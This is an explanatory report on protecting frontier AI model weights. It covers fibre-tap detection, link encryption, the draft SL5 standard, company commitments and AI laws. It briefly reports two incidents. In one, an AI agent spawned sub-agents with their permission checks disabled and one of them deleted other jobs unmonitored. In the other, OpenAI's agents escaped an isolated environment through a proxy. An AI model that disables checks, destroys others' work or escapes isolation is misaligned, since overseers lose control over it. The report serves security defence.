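In 2013, the Washington Post reported, from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA and its British counterpart GCHQ were copying traffic from the private links between Google's data centres and between Yahoo's. This interception is the closest precedent for AI companies. Google and Yahoo had left much of that traffic unencrypted because they regarded the links as their own. Both then moved to encrypt it.

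Engineers measure lost light in decibels (dB). If a tap diverts a fraction $f$ of the light, the loss is

$$L = -10 \log_{10}(1 - f)$$

Diverting 1 percent of the light from a fibre adds 0.044 dB of loss, and diverting 10 percent adds 0.46 dB. An ordinary 80-kilometre span already loses about 16 dB, at 0.2 dB per kilometre, so only 2.5 percent of the light reaches the far end. To detect a 1 percent diversion, the operator has to notice an extra 0.044 dB on top of that 16 dB.

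Those figures also show why 1 percent of the light can be enough for a thief. Just after an amplifier, where the light is strongest, a 1 percent tap collects about 40 percent as much light as the next amplifier receives 80 kilometres later. Near the end of the span, the same tap would collect only a fortieth of what it collects at the start.

Amplifier huts are worth guarding well. They are usually unstaffed, and many amplifiers have a test port that permanently diverts about 1 percent of the light so that engineers can check the signal. An attacker who connects a receiver to that port causes no additional loss. Patch panels, where technicians plug fibres together, have a similar weakness, since a splitter installed during planned maintenance looks like part of the work. Locks, cameras and inspections protect these places better than measuring the light does.

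### Watching for a tap

Several methods can reveal a tap elsewhere on the route. The table gives the best published results for each, which were obtained under very different conditions.

| Method | What it measures | How closely it locates a problem | What it has detected | Where |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Received power | Light arriving at each amplifier or receiver | To one span | Varies with the equipment | Standard equipment |
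| Power profile | Distortion in ordinary traffic | A reading every 2.1 km | Losses of a few tenths of a dB | Laboratory and field trial |
| Optical time-domain reflectometry (OTDR) | Light scattered back from a test pulse | 80 m | A 0.2% leak | Laboratory, 1,020 km |
| Brillouin sensing | Light scattered by sound waves in the glass | 3 cm | A 1% leak | Laboratory, a few metres |
| Polarisation | The direction in which the light waves vibrate | One of nine points, 10 km apart | Bends and couplers | Location in the laboratory, detection on a live ring |
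| Acoustic sensing | Vibration along the cable | Typically about 10 m | Digging | Working link, 57 km |

Received power is the easiest to monitor, because receivers and most amplifiers already report it. But temperature changes, ageing parts or a nudged connector can shift the reading by more than 0.044 dB, the loss from a 1 percent tap. An alarm sensitive enough to detect that tap would go off constantly, while one set at 0.5 dB would miss a 10 percent tap.

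Newer receivers can also locate where along the route light was lost. Strong light slightly distorts itself as it passes through glass, and the amount of distortion depends on its power. Because the signal's shape also changes as it travels, software can distinguish distortion from the first 100 kilometres from distortion added later. Sasai, Nakajima and colleagues built this calculation into the chip of a small plug-in transceiver (*Distributed Fiber Monitoring on a Coherent DSP ASIC*, 2026). On a 1,005-kilometre laboratory line, the transceiver located three deliberate faults while carrying normal traffic, with no measurable effect on the signal or on power use.

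The profile typically differed from a conventional measurement by 0.43 dB, about the loss from a tap that diverts 9 percent of the light. Comparing successive profiles may reveal smaller changes. Nokia tried a related method over more than 2,000 kilometres on research networks in Finland, Norway and Sweden. According to Nokia's account of the trial, *Seeing the invisible* (GÉANT, 2026), the method can detect losses of a few tenths of a decibel but needs more development before operators can rely on it. It also shows when a provider has rerouted leased traffic, which a customer might otherwise never learn.

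Optical time-domain reflectometry (OTDR) sends a pulse of light down the fibre and times the faint scatter that comes back. A sudden drop in the returning light marks a loss, and its delay gives the distance. In *Highly Sensitive Optical Time-Domain Reflectometry* (2025), Yarovikov, Smirnov and colleagues bent a fibre 1,009 kilometres from their instrument. They found a 1.2 percent leak without an earlier recording of the line, but the natural unevenness of the glass prevented them from reliably finding anything below 0.9 percent this way. With 20 earlier recordings for comparison, they detected a leak of 0.2 percent, or 0.01 dB.

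This result is impressive, but the test line suited the method. Ordinary amplifiers contain isolators, which let light through in only one direction, and Sasai and colleagues note that these limit the range of such instruments. Yarovikov's group, who work for the quantum technology company Terra Quantum, used two-way amplifiers every 50 kilometres. They have not yet combined the method with live data traffic or tested it on buried fibre. The comparison also assumes that nobody had tapped the line before the first recordings. That is a fair assumption for new fibre, but less so for fibre that a company bought years ago and has now repurposed.

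OTDR performed much worse in *Eavesdropper localization for quantum and classical channels via nonlinear scattering* (Popp, Sedlmeir and colleagues, 2023), where a commercial instrument missed bends that diverted as much as 10 percent of the light. It used pulses 500 times shorter than Yarovikov's, which give finer detail but return much less light, so noise probably hid the loss. A customer therefore learns very little from hearing that an operator uses OTDR without also knowing the settings.

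Popp and colleagues used Brillouin sensing instead. They sent light in from both ends of a fibre to create a tiny sound wave at one chosen point, then moved that point along the fibre. This located a 1 percent bend and a 1 percent splitter to within about 3 centimetres. It also detected a 6-centimetre piece of another manufacturer's fibre spliced into a cable of the same nominal type, so an operator could use it to check whether someone had replaced a section during an outage. But the test fibres were only metres long, and a scan fine enough to find a 3-centimetre feature would take a very long time over 1,000 kilometres.

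Adhikari and Nötzel (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Eavesdropper Detection in Optical Fiber via Stimulated Brillouin Scattering*, calculated how the detection time depends on the size of the tap. For a weak tap that diverts a fraction $\rho$ of the light, the number of test pulses needed is roughly

$$k \propto \frac{\ln(1/\lambda)}{\rho^2 E}$$

where $\lambda$ is the acceptable chance of missing the tap and $E$ is the energy of each pulse. A thief who takes a tenth as much light gets a hundred times as long before the operator notices. The thief's own signal gets weaker too, and at some point it becomes unreadable. This is a theoretical result, without an experiment.

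### Handling the cable

Polarisation monitoring is used to detect someone touching the fibre. Bending or squeezing the glass changes the direction in which the light waves vibrate, which many receivers already measure. *Variational Autoencoder Domain Adaptation for Cross-System Generalization in ML-Based SOP Monitoring* (Sadighi, Karlsson and colleagues, 2026) reports recordings of an undisturbed fibre, a tap and a gentle bend, made on an unused 21-kilometre fibre and on a working 63-kilometre ring in Dublin. A classifier trained and tested on the Dublin ring was right 97.7 percent of the time.

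An ordinary classifier trained on the unused fibre fell to 11.7 percent accuracy when moved to the Dublin ring, where guessing would have scored 33 percent. A new design raised this to 95.3 percent, and reached 73.5 percent when moved from the Dublin ring to the unused fibre. However, the first stage of its training used recordings from both links and trained it partly to classify them by event. An operator would therefore probably have to stage some taps on each new link before the monitor worked there.

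False alarms are the bigger obstacle. In the better of the two transfers, the monitor correctly recognised 97.6 percent of undisturbed recordings, each a quarter of a second long. At 345,600 recordings a day, one link would produce about 8,300 wrong readings daily. An operator could wait for many suspicious readings in a row before sounding an alarm, but this would slow the response. In the weaker transfer, the monitor also mistook about half of the gentle bends for taps.

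Ordinary polarisation readings don't show where a disturbance is. In *Experimental Demonstration of Localization in Bending Eavesdropping Using a Physics-Informed Neural Network*, Qin, Gong and colleagues trained a model to locate it on an 80-kilometre laboratory link. The model identified the right position at least 99.8 percent of the time, but it chose from only nine positions, 10 kilometres apart. It also had no "no tap" option, so it relies on another method to detect the tap first.

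Acoustic sensing can warn of a threat before anyone reaches the fibre. The instrument sends light down the cable and detects vibrations from the light that scatters back. *Threat Classification on Deployed Optical Networks Using MIMO Digital Fiber Sensing* (2024) reports 93 percent accuracy in classifying threats such as jackhammers and excavators along a working 57-kilometre link. This is useful against accidental and deliberate cable cuts, but the test didn't include a technician quietly opening a cabinet, which makes much less noise than an excavator.

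The operators publicly linked to these trials run research and education networks: Asiera in Ireland, CSC in Finland, Sikt in Norway and SUNET in Sweden. No frontier AI developer or large cloud company appears to have published which of these methods it uses on its training links, or how many taps it has found.

Even excellent monitoring would be too slow to prevent theft on its own. Yarovikov's instrument needed about three minutes for each recording, and in that time a single 800-gigabit wavelength carries 18 terabytes, enough for nine copies of a trillion-weight model. Only encryption can make the intercepted data useless, though monitoring can still reveal an attempt and lead guards to the tap.

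### Where to encrypt

Operators can encrypt the traffic at three levels:

| Level | What it encrypts | Who holds the keys | What an eavesdropper still sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optical | Everything on one wavelength | The optical terminals at each end | That the wavelength is in use |
| Ethernet (MACsec) | Each frame on one link | The switches or routers at each end | Hardware addresses, sizes and timing |
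| IP (IPsec) | Packets between two gateways | The gateways | Gateway addresses, sizes and timing |

Optical encryption hides the most, because the terminals send a constant stream even when there is no data. It adds very little delay, but it needs matching equipment at both ends, and the data is readable again as soon as it leaves the terminal. MACsec is widely available in fast switches. Every switch on the path decrypts the data, which is usually a drawback, but it matters less on a direct link because the amplifiers only strengthen the light and don't need a key. IPsec can cross any network, including one with other companies' routers, but it adds more bytes to each packet.

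An operator can combine these methods. All three normally start at the edge of the site, so they don't protect data on its way there from the training server. Protecting that part of the path requires the network cards or the accelerators to encrypt the data.

Google's 2022 statement on encryption covered traffic between its data centres as well as inside them. Microsoft has long said that Azure encrypts traffic between its data centres with MACsec. In its two Fairwater announcements, Microsoft describes the speed and reach of the AI network but doesn't mention encryption, so it is unclear whether the same practice applies there.

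### Two encryptors in a row

Control SC-8(1) of Thiergart and colleagues' draft SL5 Standard requires every connection between facilities to pass through dedicated encryption devices at each facility's boundary. An accredited laboratory must have tested the devices' cryptographic modules to Level 3 of the US standard FIPS 140-3, which includes some resistance to physical tampering. Because an encryptor may itself be faulty or compromised, SC-29 requires at least two such devices in series, from different suppliers, at each connection. This idea comes from the NSA, which calls it the "Rule of Two".

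The device nearer the servers encrypts the data, and the outer one encrypts it again. The data therefore remains protected if either the outer device has a hidden flaw or the inner one fails and lets everything through unencrypted.

As with two-person approval, the protection is much weaker if one flaw affects both encryptors. The draft counts suppliers as different if different companies produce the encryptors, but two companies can buy the same chip or use the same open-source code. A buyer should therefore ask both companies for a list of the hardware and software components in their encryptors. The two devices should also have different administrators, because otherwise one stolen password could defeat both.

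Using two devices also gives the link two points of failure. If each is out of action 0.1 percent of the time and the link stops whenever either fails, the link will be down for about 17 hours a year. Letting traffic through unencrypted during a fault would avoid this downtime but would give an attacker a reason to cause faults. The draft lists as an open question how to back up encryptors that stop traffic when they fail. Another open question is whether FIPS 140-3 Level 3 is strong enough against this attacker, or whether developers need the encryptors that the NSA certifies for classified data, which only the US government and its contractors can currently get.

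### Protected conduit

SC-8(5) adds physical protection. Any traffic from a weight enclave that leaves the guarded area must travel through a protected distribution system, as set out in the US government instruction CNSSI 7003. This is a cable route built to make access difficult and obvious, such as sealed metal conduit with alarms or inspections by guards. The government's usual rules for secure facilities require this only for unencrypted traffic, but Thiergart and colleagues require it for encrypted traffic too.

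A protected conduit is realistic between two buildings on one campus, but it would be extremely expensive over the 24 kilometres between two of Google's sites. Nobody is going to build and patrol one for the 1,130 kilometres from Wisconsin to Atlanta, so long links have to rely on encryption.

### Traffic recorded today

A large quantum computer could break the public-key methods that two sites commonly use to agree on an encryption key. An eavesdropper who records both the key exchange and the encrypted traffic now could then work out the key later and decrypt everything sent with it. AES with 256-bit keys is much less vulnerable, because the best known quantum attack on it would still take an impossibly long time.

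Weights lose value faster than many other secrets. A model stolen in 2026 and decrypted in 2036 would probably have little commercial value, though it could still reveal research methods, private training data or dangerous knowledge that safeguards block in the public model. Replacing the key exchange costs little, so there is no good reason to leave the risk in place.

The replacement is post-quantum key exchange, which uses mathematical problems that quantum computers aren't known to solve efficiently. NIST published ML-KEM as its main standard for this in August 2024. One site sends the other a public key. The other site uses it to encrypt a random secret and sends back the result, which only the first site can decrypt. In the strongest version of ML-KEM, each message is 1,568 bytes, which is negligible compared with terabytes of gradients.

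Nobody has proved that ML-KEM is secure, and the same is true of AES. Confidence in both comes from years of failed attempts to break them. That can change suddenly: in 2022 two researchers broke SIKE, a candidate for the same job as ML-KEM, with about an hour's work on a single processor core. Many designs therefore combine a classical secret $k_c$ with a post-quantum one, $k_q$:

$$k = \mathrm{KDF}(k_c \,\|\, k_q)$$

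An attacker has to recover both to get $k$. A developer with only a few sites can add a third ingredient, a random 32-byte key that a trusted employee carries between sites. No advance in mathematics would reveal that key, although a thief might steal it. The sites should also be able to switch algorithms quickly, because new cryptanalysis could weaken one with little warning.

### The NSA's objections to quantum key distribution

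Quantum key distribution (QKD) relies on physics for its security instead of on a hard mathematical problem. One site sends the other extremely faint light pulses whose quantum states encode random bits. Measuring the states disturbs them, so an eavesdropper causes errors that the two sites can detect. They then discard that key and try again.

The NSA advises against QKD for US national security systems unless several limitations are overcome. QKD produces keys but doesn't show who is at the other end, so the sites still need signatures or a key they already share. It also requires special equipment, so operators can't add it as software. Over long distances, it often relies on relay stations that handle the keys unprotected, so operators still have to guard huts along the route. The security of a real device depends on its engineering, and researchers have repeatedly attacked commercial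 systems through their detectors and lasers.

The NSA's last objection, and the most awkward for training, is that anyone who tampers with the fibre can shut down a system that stops producing keys whenever it detects an eavesdropper. Popp and colleagues cite this objection as a reason for developing their tap locator, which would let operators find and remove the intruder. Finding one on a 1,130-kilometre route would still take time. Post-quantum key exchange works over existing equipment at any distance, and a tap doesn't interrupt it, so a developer has little reason to choose QKD instead.

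### Should weight enclaves be connected at all?

Even with all this protection, the draft SL5 Standard doesn't allow a direct network link between two weight enclaves. Encrypted links may connect offices and data centres in the wider SL5 network, but any transfer that exceeds an enclave's outbound limit has to travel on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues call it an open question whether anyone can secure a long link against the most capable states, even with several encryptors in series, and have asked for evidence either way.

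The case for allowing fibre links is that cryptography is the strongest part of the system. A thief who taps a properly encrypted fibre gets random-looking bits, and with two independent encryptors, both would have to fail before the thief could read the data. The alternative is to send drives by courier, but a courier can be bribed, followed or robbed, and someone has to load and unload every drive. Large operators already depend on encrypted fibre for almost everything else.

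A fast link between sites is a risk even if its encryption is sound. A link that can exchange gradients every few seconds can also copy the whole model in about a second, so an intruder who had taken over a server at one site could pull the weights from the other through two perfectly working encryptors. The outbound limit exists to stop this, and a fast link would bypass it. Two linked enclaves therefore have to be defended as one, with twice as many entry points. Against an attacker with a $1 billion budget, this seems a stronger reason for the ban than doubts about AES.

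The ban would greatly slow training, because in ordinary synchronous training all the accelerators have to finish exchanging gradients before the next step begins. In the table, we assume that each exchange sends 2 terabytes one way and that a step takes 10 seconds.

| How often the sites exchange updates | Average speed needed | Could a courier do it over 1,130 km? |
|---|---|---|
| Every step | 1.6 Tb/s | No |
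| Every 500 steps, or 83 minutes | 3.2 Gb/s | No |
| Once a day, or every 8,640 steps | 185 Mb/s | Yes |

Sites can exchange updates less often by training separately and then merging their changes. DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind published in 2023, worked well on small models with about 500 steps between exchanges. With a daily courier, there would be 17 times as many steps between exchanges, and the sites' copies of the model could drift much further apart. Pausing training until each delivery arrived would be worse, because at $2 an hour per accelerator, leaving 100,000 idle during a 12-hour drive would cost $2.4 million.

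A developer could instead keep the whole run at one site and accept a smaller cluster. Each Fairwater site is designed for hundreds of thousands of accelerators, so the run could still be very large. But Microsoft built the network because it expects the biggest jobs to outgrow any single site.

As a speculative example, Thiergart and colleagues suggest that sites could run reinforcement learning with one exchange a day on physical drives. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that score well. Generating the attempts is much of the work, and sites can do it separately. If a second site generated 10 million tokens per second, at 17 bits each, a day's output would be about 1.8 terabytes, which fits on a single drive. A courier could deliver the drive and return with updated weights. The model generating the attempts would always be a day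 or two behind the one learning from them, and developers would have to find out how much that slows the learning.

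## What companies promise and what governments require

Developers mostly decide for themselves which controls to buy and how much to reveal about them. The table sorts public statements by six large AI companies about hardware checks, encryption, device identity and links between sites. The plans listed for Google, Microsoft and Meta and the entry for xAI come from safety frameworks those four companies published in 2025.

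| Company | In place, by its own account | Planned | Not disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Outbound limits, two-person approval, separated networks | Better data centre and server security by July 2027 | Server inspection, encryption of cluster traffic and inter-site links |
| OpenAI | "Hardware-backed security" and strong cryptography, without details | More spending on physical and supply chain security | Whether it encrypts its training network or the links between sites |
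| Google | Device identity checks where hardware allows, encryption within and between data centres | Security levels that rise with a model's abilities | Whether the encryption covers links between TPUs |
| Microsoft | Tracking of server security chips, encryption between Azure data centres | Physical limits on outgoing data for the riskiest models | Whether the Fairwater training network is encrypted |
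| Meta | Nothing specific to training clusters | Strict access limits for the riskiest models | All four subjects |
| xAI | Protection against a motivated thief without state backing | Nothing specific | All four subjects |

A company may keep strong protections secret, so the last column lists what is unknown, not what companies have failed to do. Some of the statements are also very general. Outsiders can't test OpenAI's statements that its protections grow with the capabilities of its models and that nobody gets access to its models or systems without its direct approval.

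Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, thinks the published commitments are too weak. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, an essay for the US think tank Institute for Progress, Nevo noted that Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. SL2 is not meant to stop crime syndicates or insiders. Nevo found no commitment by OpenAI to any concrete security measure, even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely.

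### Anthropic's controls and plans

Anthropic has published the most about gaps in its own security. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's summary of a 186-page company document, lists ten controls on the model weights. Besides those in the table, they include hardware security keys, a list of approved programs and hourly logins for the most powerful cloud accounts. Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten controls and did not say which six.

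One of the ten, device authorisation, might cover servers as well as laptops, but none deals with inspecting servers or encrypting the cluster network. When Anthropic described its planned controls in October 2024, its promise to buy hardware directly from vetted manufacturers applied to employees' devices.

The protections still don't cover insiders with access to the weights or state hackers who target the company, and Anthropic says no frontier developer, itself included, can currently stop those attackers. It expects the problem to get harder because new computing capacity comes from providers whose security varies, and because stealing the weights becomes relatively more attractive as Anthropic closes off ways to copy a model through its answers.

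An incident in the August report shows how far practice can lag behind a plan. An employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted many other jobs. Anthropic's monitoring covered neither the employee nor the agents, so the company learned of the problem from the missing jobs. It believes the deletion was a mistake but has no record to confirm this. It aims to record and analyse all critical development work by January 2027.

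Anthropic has also changed its mind about isolated networks. In May 2026 it doubted that they were feasible within one to two years, the period in which it thought powerful AI might arrive. By October it had built prototype environments, run workloads in them to measure the lost productivity, and started putting some of the necessary controls into production. It plans to run finished models in isolated environments soon. It hasn't published the productivity results, and it put little work into the matching physical security.

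A second project checks that a model's outputs come from the approved weights. Anthropic now signs all its internal token traffic, which has already exposed one rare and harmless fault. Such a check could catch a swap like the one at Prime Intellect. Anthropic's *Previous goals* shows that in February the company was also considering a study of confidential computing throughout model development, but that study wasn't one of the two projects it started in April.

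Anthropic is now building its own data centres, and its two new goals for data centre and server security reflect that change. Anthropic's *Platform Hardware Security* is a job advertisement for an engineer to help build firmware, startup programs and attestation for its servers. This is good evidence that the work is under way, but not that it is finished. Anthropic promises to achieve only "a strong majority" of its list of improvements by July 2027, and it does not publish the details of the list.

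### Promises that depend on competitors

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put the required protections in place before a model reached the next level of capability, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The new version dropped that commitment.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The policy recommends industry-wide security roughly equal to SL4 for models that can fully automate AI research, but Anthropic won't commit to meeting that standard on its own. It argues that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic has promised to follow the recommendations if it can be confident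 that the other relevant developers are doing the same.

Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework also recommended SL4 for a model that could fully automate AI research. The SL5 Task Force wrote its draft for a developer approaching that point. The public goals of two leading companies are therefore one level below what the task force considers necessary.

### OpenAI's 2024 proposals

In May 2024, OpenAI proposed six kinds of protection for advanced AI. It offered them as ideas for the industry to work on and set no deadlines.

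| Proposal | Position by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Accelerators that keep weights encrypted until they reach a verified chip | Nvidia sells most of the parts, but OpenAI hasn't disclosed whether it trains with them |
| Isolated networks | Partly done: OpenAI had a research environment without internet access, and its agents escaped through a proxy |
| Stronger physical and operational security in data centres | OpenAI mentions investment but gives no details |
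| Security audits designed for AI | Illinois will require independent audits from 2028 |
| AI for cyber defence | Done: OpenAI has released an agent that searches code for flaws |
| Backup defences and further research | Continuing, with no defined end |

The first proposal matters most for hardware. It has made the most technical progress, but almost all the public evidence comes from chip makers and researchers, and none of it concerns an OpenAI training run.

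### Who secures a rented cluster

Many frontier models run on somebody else's hardware. Claude runs on Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds, using three families of accelerator, according to Channel Insider's *Anthropic’s AI Push Signals Major Shift for Channel Partners*. Each combination has its own firmware, identity checks and encryption. Responsibility for a rented cluster typically divides like this:

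| Task | Model developer | Cloud provider | Chip maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarding and inspecting servers | Sets terms in the contract | Does the work | Supplies reference data |
| Updating firmware | Checks versions, if it has access | Installs updates | Writes and signs accelerator firmware |
| Isolating accelerators from the host | Turns the feature on and checks the attestation | Offers servers that support it | Builds it into the chip |
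| Encrypting cluster traffic | Requests or configures it | Runs the network | Supplies the circuits |
| Controlling the key to the weights | Decides who and what may use it | May run the key service | No role |

No company can protect the weights alone. For example, a developer can't add memory isolation to a finished chip, and a chip maker can't stop a technician from opening a server.

Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes a research design that would reduce this dependence when a model answers questions. Most of the software would have no access to the unencrypted weights. A small trusted program would decrypt them and pass them to the accelerator. It would accept only code that several engineers had reviewed and a secure server had signed. A key server would release the decryption key only after checking the program's attestation.

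That would protect the weights from much of Anthropic's own software, but less from the cloud provider. The features for sharing encrypted host memory with an accelerator weren't yet well established, so Anthropic said it would rely on its providers to secure the buildings and the hypervisor, the software that separates virtual machines. It also asked chip designers to build confidential computing into their chips, which would shrink the part of the system that everyone has to trust.

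Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued that Anthropic had probably broken its own security policy by relying on cloud providers. The policy promised protection from corporate espionage teams, yet an executive at Amazon, Google or Microsoft could send people to steal Claude's weights from the machines that hold them. He estimated about a 6 percent chance that one of the three companies would consider such a theft worth the risk within a year.

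Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy security chief, replied that the company applies the same protections in cloud environments as elsewhere. He also pointed to a May 2025 change that removed sophisticated insiders from the policy's scope. Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, thought "insiders" could reasonably include people at partner companies. Habryka estimated that this reading would expand the excluded group from 50–100 people to 2,000–3,000. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at partners had authorised access to the weights, but said he would push for clearer wording.

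A cloud company's executives seem unlikely to order a theft, since it would probably be a serious crime against a major customer. But the definition also matters for a more ordinary attack, in which a foreign agency bribes a technician. That technician can reach the same machines as one sent by an executive, and Anthropic's policy excludes insiders compromised by a state.

Contracts can fill some of these gaps. *Data Center Security* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale's advice to data centre developers, recommends assigning security duties by contract and tracing where important equipment and its firmware are designed, made, updated and serviced, and who ultimately owns each supplier. The advice covers power and cooling systems as well as networks, because an attacker who controls the cooling can stop a cluster without touching a server. A developer could also demand the right to inspect machines,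 prompt notice of break-ins and a say over who repairs its servers. Large developers have the bargaining power to get such terms, but they rarely publish their contracts.

Ordinary audits offer limited help to an SL5 customer. In a SOC 2 audit, an accounting firm tests the controls that a provider has described. ISO 27001 certification covers how a company manages its security risks. These audits can show that a provider reviews its access lists or trains its guards, but they don't normally include taking a server apart to look for an implant or trying to tap a fibre. An SL5 customer would need such tests, with results for its own machines.

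### What the law asks

The new AI laws mostly require companies to describe their security. Rules on foreign equipment are more specific but cover a different problem.

| Rule | Main duty | Specific security controls? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a framework, follow it, report critical incidents within 15 days | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish a framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours | No |
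| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Similar duties, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 | No |
| EU code of practice | Set a security goal and meet it | Yes, but companies may use equivalents |
| US rules on foreign adversaries | Avoid listed suppliers and certain investors, data deals and customers | Bans and reviews, but no duty to inspect servers |

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to explain how they protect unreleased weights from theft and unauthorised changes. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law, and the framework covers both this protection and how the company handles safety incidents. A company that breaks its published commitments faces financial penalties, as Anthropic noted when it endorsed the bill.

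That gives the published frameworks some force, but it also encourages developers to be vague. A promise of "appropriate" encryption is much harder to break than a promise to encrypt every link in a cluster. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, about the price of 33 accelerators at $30,000 each. The reporting duty is also narrow. Under SB 53, stealing or altering weights counts as a critical incident only if it injures or kills someone, so a quiet theft by a foreign state might never qualify.

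The audits in Illinois could make it harder for companies to rely on vague frameworks, because someone outside the company will have to examine what it does. The audits' value will depend on what auditors may see and what they compare it with. If auditors check only whether a company followed its own framework, they will find few faults in a company that made few commitments. They could learn much more than the public does now if they can visit data centres, read firmware records and hire specialists to test the network.

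The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to adequately protect the model and its physical infrastructure. Companies can use the voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. METR (2025), a research group that evaluates AI models, points out that the code calls for a "high-level description" of measures in place and planned. The code's security appendix is more specific and lists a register of every device that stores unreleased weights, 256-bit encryption in storage and transit, inspections for unauthorised devices, and confidential computing where appropriate. A company may substitute other measures that achieve the same objectives.

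The code is the closest thing to a legal requirement for the controls that protect a training cluster. Even so, each company sets its own security goal, which must cover at least insiders and outside attackers who lack state backing. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign.

US rules on foreign adversaries deal with ownership and origin. The government reviews some foreign investments and property purchases, limits foreign access to certain sensitive data, and controls who may buy or use advanced chips. Federal contractors generally can't use equipment from listed Chinese companies such as Huawei and ZTE, and the Federal Communications Commission won't approve new equipment from companies on its own list. From December 2027, another rule will restrict federal purchases of products containing chips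 from three Chinese manufacturers.

Banning a supplier removes the risk that its government will order it to plant a backdoor. But the NSA put its implants into equipment from an American company, Cisco, after the equipment left the factory, so a rule about where equipment comes from wouldn't have protected the buyer.

### What SL5 would demand

The draft SL5 Standard, by Thiergart and colleagues, would require much more than any of these laws. It would put every machine on the SL5 network, and every office where staff use the network, inside a "Red Zone" that follows US government rules for rooms that hold intelligence secrets. Walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier, windows are forbidden unless safety codes require them, and shielding keeps radio signals in. No wireless device may operate inside, and staff enter through a small lobby with interlocking doors.

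Only people with the highest of the draft's five clearance levels may enter unescorted, and at least two must always be present. Everyone else, including a chip maker's repair staff, needs a constant escort. Repairs would need little extra labour. If a cluster with half a million parts needs 27 replacements a day and each takes an hour, having two people do every job adds 27 working hours a day. Finding, vetting and monitoring enough trusted people is harder. Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether a private company can vet staff well enough without the government's help.

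New training data would also have to stay in a separate area while software checked it for hidden attacks and people reviewed whatever the software flagged. According to the draft, nobody can yet reliably detect such attacks when they are designed by a skilled adversary. Building the screening system therefore requires a research breakthrough as well as money.

Tighter security would affect researchers' daily work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who studied the related problem of protecting research ideas, concluded that defending against highly capable states could require isolated facilities and restrictions on remote work, travel and communication. Some measures might need government support and years of preparation. A company that imposed all these measures alone could lose staff to competitors, as well as losing time to code review. Evidence such as Anthropic's unpublished productivity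 tests would help in estimating these effects.

### The case for starting now

The SL5 Task Force asks companies to be ready to switch to this way of working by 2028 or 2029, not to adopt it today. The schedule depends on buildings and chips, since a developer can't easily add shielding to a finished data centre.

Anthropic thinks AI could plausibly automate the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027, and OpenAI expects automated researchers by 2028, according to Thiergart and colleagues. If either forecast is right, the models that the standard is meant to protect may exist before the protections are in place.

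Nevo argues that companies won't close the gap alone, because they bear only part of the harm from a theft and the first to pay for strong security falls behind its competitors. He proposes a national programme lasting two to three years. The government would study whether an SL5 data centre is feasible, build small pilot sites that run models but don't train them, and then build full-size facilities with private companies. The government would own these facilities and partnerships would run them, much like the US Department of Energy's national laboratories.

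The programme would also pay for tamper-resistant hardware, map the supply chain down to individual components and perhaps stockpile critical parts. Every quarter, the NSA, the CIA and US Cyber Command would attack important AI systems using previously unknown software flaws, physical break-ins and insiders' passwords. These exercises might be the most useful part of the programme because they would test whole systems against attackers with a state's skills, which no published test of a frontier developer has done.

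Nevo puts the cost of the full-size facilities at tens of billions of dollars. That figure mostly reflects the price of large AI data centres, since 100,000 accelerators alone would cost about $3 billion at $30,000 each. Nobody appears to have published an estimate of how much SL5 would add to the price of an ordinary cluster.

### Why critics doubt it

Some people who have done high-security work expect companies to reject the demands for isolation and supply chain control. In their experience, organisations ask for the highest level of assurance, learn what it requires, refuse, and then adopt something much weaker under the same name. Anthropic's refusal to commit even to SL4 alone fits this prediction. The company's progress on isolated environments between May and October counts somewhat against the prediction, although running a finished model in isolation is much easier than doing research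 there.

A deeper objection is that nothing will protect a file in daily use for years against one of the world's best intelligence agencies. SL5 is defined only as a level at which a system could "plausibly" stop most such operations. Repeated attempts also make a breach more likely. If two states each tried once a year for three years, a site with a 90 percent chance of defeating each attempt would have only about a 53 percent chance of defeating all six.

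Supporters can answer that 53 percent is far better than an unprotected site would offer, and that the attacker loses money, people and secret techniques with each failed operation. Delaying a theft by a year might also matter a great deal if AI is improving quickly. Nevo adds that most of the measures would be worth having anyway, because they would stop the many attackers who are weaker than a top state.

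Much of the dispute comes down to how likely the preparations are to work. In simplified form, preparing is worthwhile if

$$p \times q \times L > c$$

where $p$ is the chance that a developer will need SL5, $q$ is the chance that the preparations then prevent a disaster, $L$ is the loss from that disaster and $c$ is the cost of preparing. Suppose preparation costs $5 billion and there is a 20 percent chance of needing it. If it would work half the time, it pays off for any loss above $50 billion. If it would work only one time in 20, the loss would have to exceed $500 billion.

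People who expect AI to decide the balance of power between states may accept even the second figure. Others would spend the money on limiting the damage after a theft or on deterring attacks, which the experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked first among AI security priorities. A pilot site like the one Nevo proposes, with a state-level team trying to break in, would give both sides a better estimate of $q$ and cost much less than a full-size facility.
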